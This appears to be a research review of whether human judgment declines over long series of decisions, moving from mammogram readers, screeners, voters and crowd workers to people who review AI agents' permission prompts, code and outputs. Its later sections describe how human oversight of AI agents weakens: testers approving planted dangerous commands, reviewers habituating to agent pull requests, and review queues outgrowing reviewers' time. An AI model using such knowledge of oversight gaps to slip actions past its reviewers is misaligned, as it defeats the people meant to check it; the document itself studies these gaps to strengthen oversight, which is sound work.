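When signals are rare, people can detect fewer of them over time even without fatigue. In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published experiments and found that people tend to overestimate at first how often signals will appear. As they learn the true rate, they respond less often and detect fewer signals. This is a sensible adjustment that an observer who never tired would also make. It can't be the whole explanation for the mammogram readers, who see at least 5,000 women a year and know how rare cancer is. Their recall rate rose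 again after each break, to 4.7% after a gap of at least 20 minutes and to 5% after a night's rest, so something other than learning must have changed during the session.

Rational inattention is one possible explanation. In this theory, as attention takes more effort, people drift towards the answer that is usually right, which in screening is "nothing there". The mammogram results may therefore not apply to a reviewer when 30% of items are bad, because the same drift would let through many more bad items.

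### Breaks and changes of task

In laboratory experiments, breaks can limit the decline in performance. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it.

Breaks have improved accuracy much less in tests with realistic images. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2019), in *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, compared professional screeners who worked for an hour nonstop with others who had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and found no difference in performance. According to their later article, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), the shift in the screeners' criterion came from the rarity of targets. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress.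 Chavaillaz and colleagues gave novices ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and the three groups performed equally well. Because everyone could rest, that experiment is evidence about the timing of breaks, not about whether people need them.

In breast screening, too, readers felt more tired without becoming less accurate. In *Take a break*, two groups of experienced readers examined 40 three-dimensional mammograms, one group with a break and one without. In the group without a break, 44% reported more fatigue afterwards, compared with 33% in the other group, and their blinks became longer, a physical sign of tiredness. Accuracy did not differ between the groups or decline during the session. Group assignment depended partly on where readers worked, and 40 cases is a short session, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the break.

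The comparison between the two groups in the four-month airport trial comes closest to testing rotation. Screeners who changed position after about 20 minutes caught 85.7% of planted threats on average, and those who could stay for up to an hour caught 85.5%. With around 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the true gap could be 4 points in either direction. The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, because screeners could stop early. Many said that continuing became difficult after 30 to 40 minutes.

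Mammogram readers recall more healthy women for further tests when they are rested, so frequent compulsory breaks would probably increase unnecessary testing. The data do not clearly show that breaks would help readers find more cancers.

### Pace, feedback and skill

A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas the jumps of Mackworth's clock hand lasted only a moment, so observers who looked away missed them. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Spencer and Schurman found no decline over four hours when people inspected metal for flaws at their own pace. When the signal stays in view, a lapse of attention delays workers by a few seconds but doesn't make them miss the target, unless a queue or a quota forces them to move on.

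Feedback on performance often reduces the decline, which is some evidence about its cause. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), students watched for a zero among similar-looking letters, each shown for a twenty-fifth of a second. Every 90 letters, the task paused for ten seconds, and half of the students saw their score for that block. In the first experiment, with 595 students, d′ (a measure of how well they could tell the zero from the letters) fell by about 0.7 in nine minutes without feedback and by about 0.1 with it. In a second, 18-minute experiment, feedback roughly halved the decline.

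Both groups rested equally, so a store of attention that runs down can't easily explain why feedback kept performance up. The students evidently still had some ability they weren't using. Earlier researchers had found benefits even from false feedback, which contains no information about how the person is doing, so part of the effect probably comes from people trying harder when someone seems to be tracking their performance.

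The third experiment weakens this evidence. It used nearly the same task with 281 students at a different university, and feedback made no difference. These students were better at the task from the start, and their d′ fell by only 0.05 to 0.08 per block, compared with about 0.12 for the students without feedback in the second experiment. Robison and colleagues suspect that feedback mainly helps people with lower cognitive ability. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

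Skill may protect people in a similar way, but field studies can't easily separate it from the other advantages of working professionals. Mammogram readers are highly trained, but they also choose their own pace, regularly see audits of their results and know that a mistake could be fatal. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six studies of people reading test sets of 27 to 100 medical images with unusually many abnormalities. The 2024 mammogram paper cites that work as an example of a vigilance decrement, so training alone doesn't seem to prevent one. Because nobody's health is at stake in a test set, readers have less reason to look again at a doubtful image.

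## Long series of choices among options

Screeners judge images one at a time, and researchers can check whether they were right. In other jobs, people repeatedly choose among options, such as which proposal to fund or which of two drafts to keep, and there is usually no right answer. Researchers instead look at whether people accept defaults or skip choices more often as they go on, and whether their choices become less consistent.

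### Configuring a car

Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, ran three field experiments on people who configured custom-made suits or cars. The researchers varied the order of the features. This changed how likely people were to accept the firm's suggested default, which in turn changed the design of the suits and the design and price of the cars.

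Sheena Iyengar, one of the researchers, describes the car experiment in *A Better Choosing Experience*, a strategy+business article she wrote with Kanika Agrawal. Customers of a German carmaker made eight design choices with 144 options in total. One group began with the interior colour (56 options) and the exterior colour (26 options), and worked down to the interior style and the gearshift (four options each). The other group made the same choices in reverse order. Buyers who started with the long lists considered every option carefully at first, then grew tired and settled for the defaults. They also ended up less satisfied with their cars.

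The experiment avoids the main weakness of court and clinic records, because the same choice came early for some people and late for others. Buyers in the first group chose the four-option feature last, after going through 140 other options, while buyers in the second group chose it first.

However, both groups made the same number of choices, so the experiment doesn't test whether people choose worse after making more decisions. If only the number of decisions mattered, both groups should have accepted more defaults by the eighth choice. The difference must come from how demanding the early choices were. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), a conference paper by the same team, explains this difference by combining ego depletion with short-sightedness. On this account, people put effort into each choice almost as though it were their last, so a long list of options at the start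 leaves them depleted for the rest.

Habit could produce the same result without fatigue. *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* describes research by Levav, Reinholtz and Lin (2012), who found that people search through more options when the sets grow from one choice to the next. A buyer who starts with four options can easily examine them all and may keep doing so when there are 56, while one who starts with 56 learns to stop early and may then give little thought to a choice of four gearshifts. A rest halfway through should restore a tired buyer, but there is no obvious reason for it to change a habit, so it would help to separate the two explanations.

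Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021), in *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, found the same pattern in a randomised experiment with 596 people, where those who started with the longest lists accepted more defaults. But this group also found the choices easier and were more satisfied with them, the opposite of what Iyengar and Agrawal report about the car buyers. Figl and colleagues think that the easy choices at the end shaped people's overall impression.

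This disagreement matters because satisfaction is the best evidence these experiments offer on whether people chose badly. According to the conference paper, a firm could raise its revenue by choosing the order of features and the default. A buyer who accepts an expensive default because they are tired loses money, but accepting the default is the right choice for someone who doesn't care about gearshifts. The increase in accepted defaults late in the sequence is therefore clear evidence that order affects choices, but weak evidence that the choices get worse.

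### The same contest in different places on the ballot

American voters often decide dozens of contests on a single ballot, from the presidency to local school boards and propositions, which are proposed laws that they accept or reject. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used differences between neighbourhoods' ballots in San Diego County elections from 1992 to 2002. Statewide propositions came after the contests for office, so if one precinct had a state senate race and another did not, the same proposition appeared one place lower on the first precinct's ballot.

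Augenblick and Nicholson found that voters who faced more decisions before a contest were more likely to skip it. Those who did vote were more likely to support the status quo or choose the first candidate listed. They estimate that without this "choice fatigue", abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the propositions would have passed instead of failing.

Approval of a proposition fell by about 0.12 percentage points for each place further down the ballot. A proposition that moved down 20 places would lose about 2.4 points, which matters only if the vote is close. Rejecting a proposition takes as much effort as accepting it, since the voter marks a box either way, and only abstaining takes no effort. A shift towards "no" fits the status-quo theory, but it may also mean that voters who have thought less about a proposal sensibly distrust it.

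Other records seem at first to contradict this result. Texas has assigned the order of its propositions by lottery since 1986, and across 240 propositions up to 2015 the correlation between position and approval was practically zero (−0.01). In California, approval fell by about 0.5 points for each place down the ballot between 1958 and 2014, but the law there put proposals from the legislature, of which voters approved 72%, ahead of proposals from citizens, of which they approved 37%. A comparison with pre-election polls, which measured each proposition's popularity regardless of its position, showed no reliable effect of position.

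The Texas lottery rules out an effect as large as California's raw trend, but not one as small as San Diego's. If approval rates typically vary by about 10 points between propositions, and positions by about five places, an effect of 0.12 points per place would produce a correlation of only about −0.06. With 240 propositions, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.13 in either direction. The lottery also changes the order only within the block of propositions, while in San Diego the whole block moved down behind other contests.

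Los Angeles County (2024) reports on a pilot that began in 2020 and moved local contests to the top of the ballot and the presidency to near the bottom. Moving a contest down by one place reduced the votes cast in it by about 0.2%, under both the old order and the new one. Participation rose by 11.6% in mayoral contests and 16.8% in city council contests, and fell by 2.5% in the presidential contest. The county introduced new voting machines and replaced assigned polling places with vote centres at the same time, so the new order may not account for all of these changes in participation.

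The presidential contest lost few votes, which suggests that voters who skip contests are mostly unwilling rather than unable to go on. Many reached the end of a long ballot and still voted in the contest they cared about, although some may have gone straight to it. An opportunity-cost theory would predict this, because voters have more reason to spend effort on contests that matter more to them.

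If people in San Diego skipped contests at a similar rate to people in Los Angeles, some of those who kept voting probably switched to no. Skipping alone could lower a proposition's approval if the people who skipped it would mostly have voted yes. But if opinion is evenly split and a proposition loses 0.2% of its votes with each place down the ballot, approval would fall by only 0.1 points per place, even if every lost vote would have been a yes. Approval in San Diego fell by slightly more, 0.12 points per place.

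### Separating noise from changed preferences

Where there is no default to fall back on, fatigue could make choices more random, or it could change what people care about. A choice model can tell these apart. In the logit model, the standard one, each option has a value to the person, made up of its features and how much the person cares about each of them. The person picks the option that seems best at that moment, which is its value plus some random noise. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

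P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ × (value of A − value of B)))

Here μ is the scale factor, which is high when there is little noise. If μ is close to zero, the person is about equally likely to choose either option. This is the rational-inattention formula for a person who starts with no reason to favour either option, with μ in place of 1/λ, so a rise in the cost of attention would appear in the data as a fall in scale.

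An analyst can't measure μ from one set of choices, because a person who cares little about quality may choose exactly like someone who cares a lot but chooses noisily. But the analyst can compare early choices with late ones. If only noise has grown, the estimated weights on all the features shrink in the same proportion, but if preferences have changed, some shrink more than others.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two proposals, one of which is better but more expensive. In the first pair below, the better proposal scores two points higher on quality and costs €1,000 more. In the second, it scores one point higher and costs €1,600 more. The numbers are invented.

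| | Weight on a quality point | Weight on €1,000 of cost | What a quality point is worth | Picks the better proposal, first pair | Picks the better proposal, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early choices | 1.0 | −0.5 | €2,000 | 82% | 55% |
| Late choices, more noise | 0.6 | −0.3 | €2,000 | 71% | 53% |
| Late choices, less concern for quality | 0.6 | −0.5 | €1,200 | 67% | 45% |

In the second row, the scale has fallen by 40%. All the choice shares have moved closer to 50%, but the person still favours the same proposal in each pair and would still pay €2,000 for a point of quality. In the third row, the person now prefers the cheaper proposal in the second pair. The two kinds of decline are hard to tell apart from the first pair alone, because the better proposal's share falls to 71% in one case and 67% in the other.

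To test for a drift towards the default, the analyst adds a constant to the value of the default, or of the option listed first, and checks whether this constant grows as the series goes on. The scale then corresponds roughly to d′ in yes-or-no judgments, and the constant to the criterion.

Transport and health economists use surveys of this kind to estimate what people would pay for a faster journey or a safer treatment. They can test for fatigue by letting the scale differ between early and late questions. But the scale can also rise as people learn how the task works and what they want, so a constant scale doesn't rule out fatigue. Someone who answers one question in ten at random, without reading it, will look noisier on average, but will also get some very obvious choices wrong, which a modest fall in scale would hardly ever cause. Researchers can check for such lapses by including a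 few pairs in which one option is better in every respect.

### Thirty choices between candidates

Political scientists often ask people to choose between two invented candidates, and asking each person to make many choices gives more precise results. In 2015, a series of experiments tested the limits of this approach. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 4,921 people were paid $1.25 to make 30 choices each between two invented presidential candidates. Each candidate's profile listed 4 to 20 facts, from policy positions to favourite sport, and always included education and party. If people stopped paying attention, these two facts should have influenced their choices less and less.

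| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education on the chance of being chosen | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Effect of party on the chance of being chosen | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Variation in choices explained by education and party | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, which is too early for fatigue. People may have read the first pair more carefully. Between the second choice and the thirtieth, the effect of education fell by 8% and that of party by 2%. Each effect has a standard error of about one point, so changes this small could be chance. Even if every effect really shrank by 8%, a person who picked the better proposal 82% of the time would still pick it 80% of the time. The results were similar for 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel, and few Mechanical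 Turk participants dropped out.

The influence of the candidates' age, military service and policy positions also held up, which suggests that voters had not stopped reading everything else and used party as an easy shortcut. The bigger limitation is that 30 choices are not many, and most Americans already have opinions about presidential candidates. People who had to compare 30 pairs of technical proposals might tire much sooner. Long surveys can reduce effort, since people answer later questions in ordinary questionnaires faster and more uniformly.

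### Crowd workers over weeks and months

People who label images for AI training make much longer series of choices. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed nearly nine million labels from workers on Mechanical Turk. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The most active 1% of the description writers did the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days of that task.

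Accuracy hardly changed from the start to the end of a worker's time on the job among those who completed at least 100 tasks. Accuracy in the first two kinds of work is the share of a worker's entries that other workers judged correct, and accuracy in checking is how often the worker agreed with the majority.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
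| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers' time per item also fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. This looks like an effect of practice, and Hata and colleagues conclude that long-term fatigue did not noticeably affect quality.

The writers repeated themselves more over time, which the accuracy figures don't measure. The share of word pairs that were unique within two consecutive tasks fell from 82% to 78% among description writers and from 61% to 54% among question writers. About 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers began using generic phrases that would fit almost any image. Their entries were still correct but less useful for training a system to tell images apart.

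These results reveal little about changes within a single day, because Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each worker's total tasks. Suppose a worker does the same number of tasks on each of ten days, getting worse every afternoon and recovering overnight. Each tenth of the worker's record then covers one full day, so accuracy looks constant. The results are good evidence against a decline that builds up over weeks, but they could miss a daily decline entirely.

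The workers could also stop whenever they liked, and many did. Hata and colleagues examined this in an experiment with 1,134 workers who checked descriptions of images. Each task contained 58 descriptions, including three with known answers, such as "a very tall sailboat" attached to a picture of a woman in a white dress. The researchers set the minimum score for acceptance at 96% of the most recent known-answer items for one group and 70% for the other, and told only half of each group their score and the minimum.

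The minimum made no detectable difference to accuracy, which averaged between 93% and 95% in all four groups, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who knew they had to reach 96%, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Workers who knew 70% was enough mostly carried on, and their scores often recovered.

As with the mammogram readers, the people still working at the end of a long series are therefore not a fair sample of those who started. The known-answer items were also deliberately obvious, so they would detect a worker who had stopped looking but not one who had become slightly worse at difficult judgments.

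As with airport screeners, accuracy differed more between workers than it changed over time for each worker. A worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when the prediction was the average of all workers. Here too, selecting good workers should improve quality more than limiting their time on the job, at least if they can take breaks when they want.

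### Choosing among computer-generated candidates

In interactive evolutionary search, a computer program generates a set of candidates, such as images or melodies, and a person picks the ones they like best. The program combines and slightly alters these to produce the next generation, and the process repeats. People tire of choosing, so designers generally show few candidates at a time and run few generations.

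A user's choices in such a search would become less consistent even without fatigue, because each generation descends from the user's earlier favourites and the candidates grow more alike. A user with a scale of 1 picks the better of two candidates 82% of the time when it is worth 1.5 more than the other, but only 57% of the time when the difference has shrunk to 0.3. An analyst who ignored the shrinking differences would mistake this drop for a large loss of concentration.

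The shrinking differences also limit the harm fatigue can do. The table shows the average value lost per choice, which is the chance of picking the worse candidate multiplied by the difference in value. The tired user's scale is 0.6, as in the earlier example.

| Difference between the two candidates | Fresh user | Tired user | Extra loss from fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, early in the search | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
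| 0.3, late in the search | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

By the time the user is tired, a wrong choice hardly matters. When people choose among unrelated proposals, though, late errors can matter as much as early ones, because the difference between the best and second-best proposals may be as large at the 180th choice as at the fifth.

People who compare AI answers for training do similar work. They see two answers to the same question and say which is better, and a model then learns to predict their choices. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, the logit model for two options with one scale for every comparison, so a choice made at the end of a long session counts as much as one made at the start.

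If fatigue only adds noise, it does limited damage. Suppose half of the comparisons come from fresh people with a scale of 1 and half from tired people with a scale of 0.6. A true difference of 1.5 between two answers would then look like about 1.2. The better answer would still rank higher, but the company would need more comparisons to be equally sure.

Shortcuts could do more harm than random errors. If tired people tend to pick whichever answer appears first, random ordering makes the errors cancel out on average. But if they tend to pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the errors don't cancel out, and the model learns that people prefer long answers. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this. A company could detect it by showing the same pairs to different people at random points in their sessions and checking whether length, or any other easily visible feature,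 influences later choices more than earlier ones.

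## People reviewing AI outputs for long periods

Several groups of people now judge AI output for hours at a time. Some compare AI answers for training. Programmers check code written by AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little help. Agents also ask their users for permission before running commands that could do damage. Many papers and policy documents state that this kind of review wears people down, but few researchers have measured whether people review worse as a session goes on.

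### Claims about fatigue and their sources

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) state that decision fatigue "erodes scrutiny through repeated approval requests" until people approve by reflex. They list it among several well-studied mechanisms and cite two works for the whole list, a 1997 article on how people use and misuse automation and a 2022 literature review on overreliance on AI. Both works are mainly about how far people trust machines, not whether decisions get worse over a long series. Three months later a legal paper, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), repeated the claim, citing the Australian report.

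Other papers use the term just as loosely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists decision fatigue among the side effects of using AI for everyday decisions, based on one 2025 paper. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off the approval prompts, which the paper attributes to decision fatigue. But these users made a single decision to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, which a fresh person might also make, rather than a long series of decisions that got worse.

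"Approval fatigue" is a narrower term for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites four works for it: a working paper on traps for AI agents, an anonymous web encyclopedia of coding patterns, a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles, and a post by the AI company Anthropic. The boredom study is the closest to evidence, but a supervisor of vehicles mostly waits for something to happen, whereas an agent's user has to answer every prompt.

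In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its agent for programmers, Anthropic says that approval fatigue develops over time and that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This figure is an average, so it can't show whether users become less careful. If 93 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands that the user wants, a perfectly careful user will approve 93% of them on the first day and on the last.

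Some researchers build assumptions about fatigue into their models. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method for dividing work between an AI system and a person. It assumes that the person's accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with workload, along a curve that designers can adjust. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares policies for when an agent should ask permission, and assumes that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next. The ranking of the policies changes with the strength of this assumed effect, so the comparison can't settle which policy is best until someone measures the effect in people.

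Practitioners say the work tires them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers describe becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes a programmer who feels more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long. As with the intensive care doctors, these accounts don't show that people make more mistakes.

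### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the agent in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company that ran the study recorded whether the tester approved it.

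The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is large and is what decision fatigue predicts. By the conversion that Glöckner used for the parole rulings, it is a d of about 0.75, similar to the decline in the newer Israeli cases. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, if every tester belonged to one of these two groups, about 300 must have seen the command late to produce the overall average of 13.6%.

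The cause is much less clear. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it decided when to show the command. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more prompts by then and would make up more of the late group. These testers might have been just as careless at their fifth prompt. Choosing the command's position at random for each tester would largely remove this problem.

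A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has also learned that the commands are usually harmless. That alone might make the tester more willing to approve the next one, like the watchers who learn how rare their signals are.

The published figures don't include how often testers refused harmless commands, so they can't show whether testers got worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones (lower sensitivity, or d′) or only became readier to approve (a change in response bias). Users of the product reject about 3% of prompts. If testers wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands throughout the session, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If that rate fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, their d′ stayed at about 0.9 and they only became readier to approve.

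Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts. That is a reason to replicate the result, though small choices in the analysis are unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

Even at face value, the decline explains little of the testers' failure to stop dangerous commands. They refused only 17% of these commands at the beginning of a session. If they had kept up that rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. That is about 36 more, compared with the 910 they let through.

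People catch many more threats when looking for them is their only job. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer's blog post on scalex.dev about an online game, reports that players missed about a third of threats over 40,000 plays, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The commands and the people differed, and the developer accepts that some of the game's prompts were ambiguous because players lacked context. Still, the most obvious difference is that the players were looking for threats while the testers were trying to finish a task.

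### Code, essays and fact-checks

Code reviewers appear to become more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI agents. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months, with a median of 17 per person. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% (a d of about 0.17 by the same conversion), and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

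Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, between the first and last tenth of reviews. They pooled everyone's reviews and ordered them by how many each person had already done, so the last tenth may come mainly from the people who did the most reviews. The comparison between the two halves of each person's reviews is more reliable.

They interpret the change as habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code from the agents could explain both results, since reviewers who find fewer problems would approve more and comment less even if they read just as carefully. The rise in approval rates was clear only for GitHub Copilot, the agent with the most reviewers, and improvements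 in Copilot could explain it.

Two of Yu and colleagues' checks make a general loosening of standards less likely. The typical pull request did not get smaller over the period, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell while approval of agents' code rose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither check rules out improvement in the agents, because they had no measure of the code's quality. The study also can't show anything about a single working day, since a median of 17 reviews could be spread over months.

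Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, compared judges' choices across each session and found no change. The 251 judges read pairs of short opinion essays and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers had used the same chatbot, but one had been warned that a detection tool would scan the text. Judges chose the warned writer's essay 54.1% of the time in the first third of a session, 54.3% in the middle third and 54.0% in the last.

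This result is weak evidence against fatigue. The judges answered about eight pairs each on average, and people finished only 76 of the 315 sessions they started. Each third contains roughly 670 answers, so a change of about 5 points could be due to chance. The judges' preference was only 4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so it could have disappeared without producing a statistically significant difference. Choosing the more human-sounding of two essays is also a different skill from finding errors.

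*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers who judged whether statements were true spent much longer on the first statements than on the last, and searched for evidence less often as they went on. They were not reviewing AI output, but checking an AI system's factual claims would be very similar work. The study lists learning, fatigue and boredom as possible reasons for the drop in searches. As with the mammogram readers, working faster does not necessarily mean judging less accurately.

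There appears to be no comparable study of people who check AI-written documents for errors. Among the measurements above, only Anthropic's recorded where in the session people saw an item whose right answer the researchers knew.

### Four causes of weak review

A reviewer who approves a flawed item at four in the afternoon may be tired. They may also have paid little attention all day, have good reason to trust the system, or have too many items to read, and these causes need different remedies.

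Interviews suggest that people often check less on purpose. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without careful evaluation. They said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use output directly for a high-value task but readily accepted it for minor ones. Another paid less attention when in a hurry because the work had to get done. Others realised only later, when something went wrong, that they had not checked carefully.

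None of these reasons requires a long series of decisions. Low attention from the start probably explains most of the failures in Anthropic's experiment, where the testers' sessions had no real consequences. Some interviewed users said they kept prompting an agent and approving its actions while caring only whether the final result worked. An employer who counts clicks would record them as active reviewers.

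People do object when they care about the answer. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. People often reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But general decision fatigue would be an odd explanation for the low rate on permission prompts, given how often users reject plans.

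Checking an AI system less can be sensible when it is usually right. One interviewed user described examining a system's work at first, then handing the job over once it had done well. If a check takes two minutes and always catches a flaw, finding each flaw takes an average of 20 minutes of checking when one item in ten is flawed, and 200 minutes when one in a hundred is. In the second case, checking everything is worthwhile only if missing a flaw would be worse than losing that much of the reviewer's time. That would justify checking for a command that deletes a company's customer records, but not for a typo in an internal memo.

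Whether reviewers should trust a system depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does, and they may misjudge both. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports on five people who checked AI-generated video advertisements while seeing an AI judge's findings. They accepted 75% of its findings about how a product appeared, although only 46% of such findings had been correct when compared separately with labels from people who could not see them. If 46% were also correct in the main round, at least 29 of every 100 findings were wrong but accepted. The main round had no independent labels, so the paper leaves open how much of this was excessive trust. The judge may also have pointed out real faults that unaided people overlook.

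Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some defects caused a visible failure, while silent ones passed the automatic checks. Of the 24 people who met a silent defect straight after a visible failure, 12 resolved it, compared with 1 of the 11 who had a correct task in between. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

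If the gap is real, scrutiny rose without any rest and fell again after a single good result. People were probably responding to the most recent result, since exhaustion would not produce this pattern. Well-calibrated trust would not either, because one correct answer is weak evidence about the next. Many participants were also very confident while missing silent defects, so asking reviewers how carefully they are working is unlikely to reveal the problem.

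Some reviewers simply receive more than they can read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. The reviewer of 200 items who spends two minutes on each has 400 minutes of work. If the AI system produces 300 items, the reviewer must either leave 100 unread or spend 80 seconds on each. Quality then falls even if the reviewer is as alert at the end of the day as at the start.

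Naito cites evidence from patent offices that less time per item lowers quality. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This evidence concerns time pressure rather than fatigue.

AI companies may already be at this limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen, though this could partly reflect better code, as in the study by Yu and colleagues. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", but someone who has stopped reading code can't be making fatigued judgments about it.

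The four causes predict different patterns if the same people review items with known answers over several days.

| Cause | Flaws caught early on the first day | Later in the same session | The next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline over the session | Many | Fewer | Many again |
| Low attention from the start | Few | Few | Few |
| Trust in a system that is usually right | Many, if the system is new to the reviewer | Fewer, as good results build up | Still fewer |
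| More output than anyone can read | Depends on the queue | Fewer if the queue grows | Depends on the queue |

The causes can occur together. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests growing backlogs as well as growing trust. Tired reviewers may also rely on a trusted system more than rested reviewers do.

### What a test would need

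Suppose that a reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws in the first half of a session and that researchers want to detect a fall to 85% in the second. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, called 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of flawed items in each half is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

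where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. The items can come from many reviewers. If one item in ten is flawed, each half needs about 6,800 items in total. The table gives the same calculation for other declines, and the last column assumes that each reviewer judges 200 items in a day.

| Flaws caught, first half | Flaws caught, second half | Flawed items in each half | All items in each half, if one in ten is flawed | Reviewer-days |
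|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 200 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 | 6,800 | 68 |
| 80% | 76% | 1,680 | 16,800 | 168 |

The loss in the last row is roughly what the mammogram readers' stricter criterion would cause. Small declines take much larger studies to detect. If the reviewers' decline were only as large as the upper limit for the Swedish nurses, their catch rate would fall from 90% to about 88%, and detecting that would take nearly 5,000 flawed items in each half.

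Making half the items flawed would cut the 68 reviewer-days to 14, but it would also make the flaws easier to catch, just as baggage screeners catch common targets more easily than rare ones. The flaws have to resemble the AI system's real mistakes, because reviewers will catch obvious flaws no matter how long they have been working.

The calculation treats every item as independent evidence, but reviewers differ in how much they tire. It would therefore be better to have 68 people work one day each than seven people work ten days each. Comparing each person's early items with their own late ones removes most of the effect of differences in skill.

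Software should put the items in a random order for each reviewer. Everyone should work for the same length of time, so that reviewers who are doing badly can't drop out, as many of the crowd workers did. The researchers should also decide in advance how to define "early" and "late", which reviewers to exclude and which comparison is the main one. The sound items, about 6,100 in each half, show whether reviewers are also rejecting more good work, which is needed to calculate d′.

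The watching tasks would suggest that any decline is complete by about item 15. Comparing halves could still miss a decline that early, because items 16 to 100 would pull down the first half's average. To measure the first 15 items separately, researchers would need about 680 flawed items in that group too. With one or two flawed items per reviewer, that would take roughly 450 people, each starting fresh.

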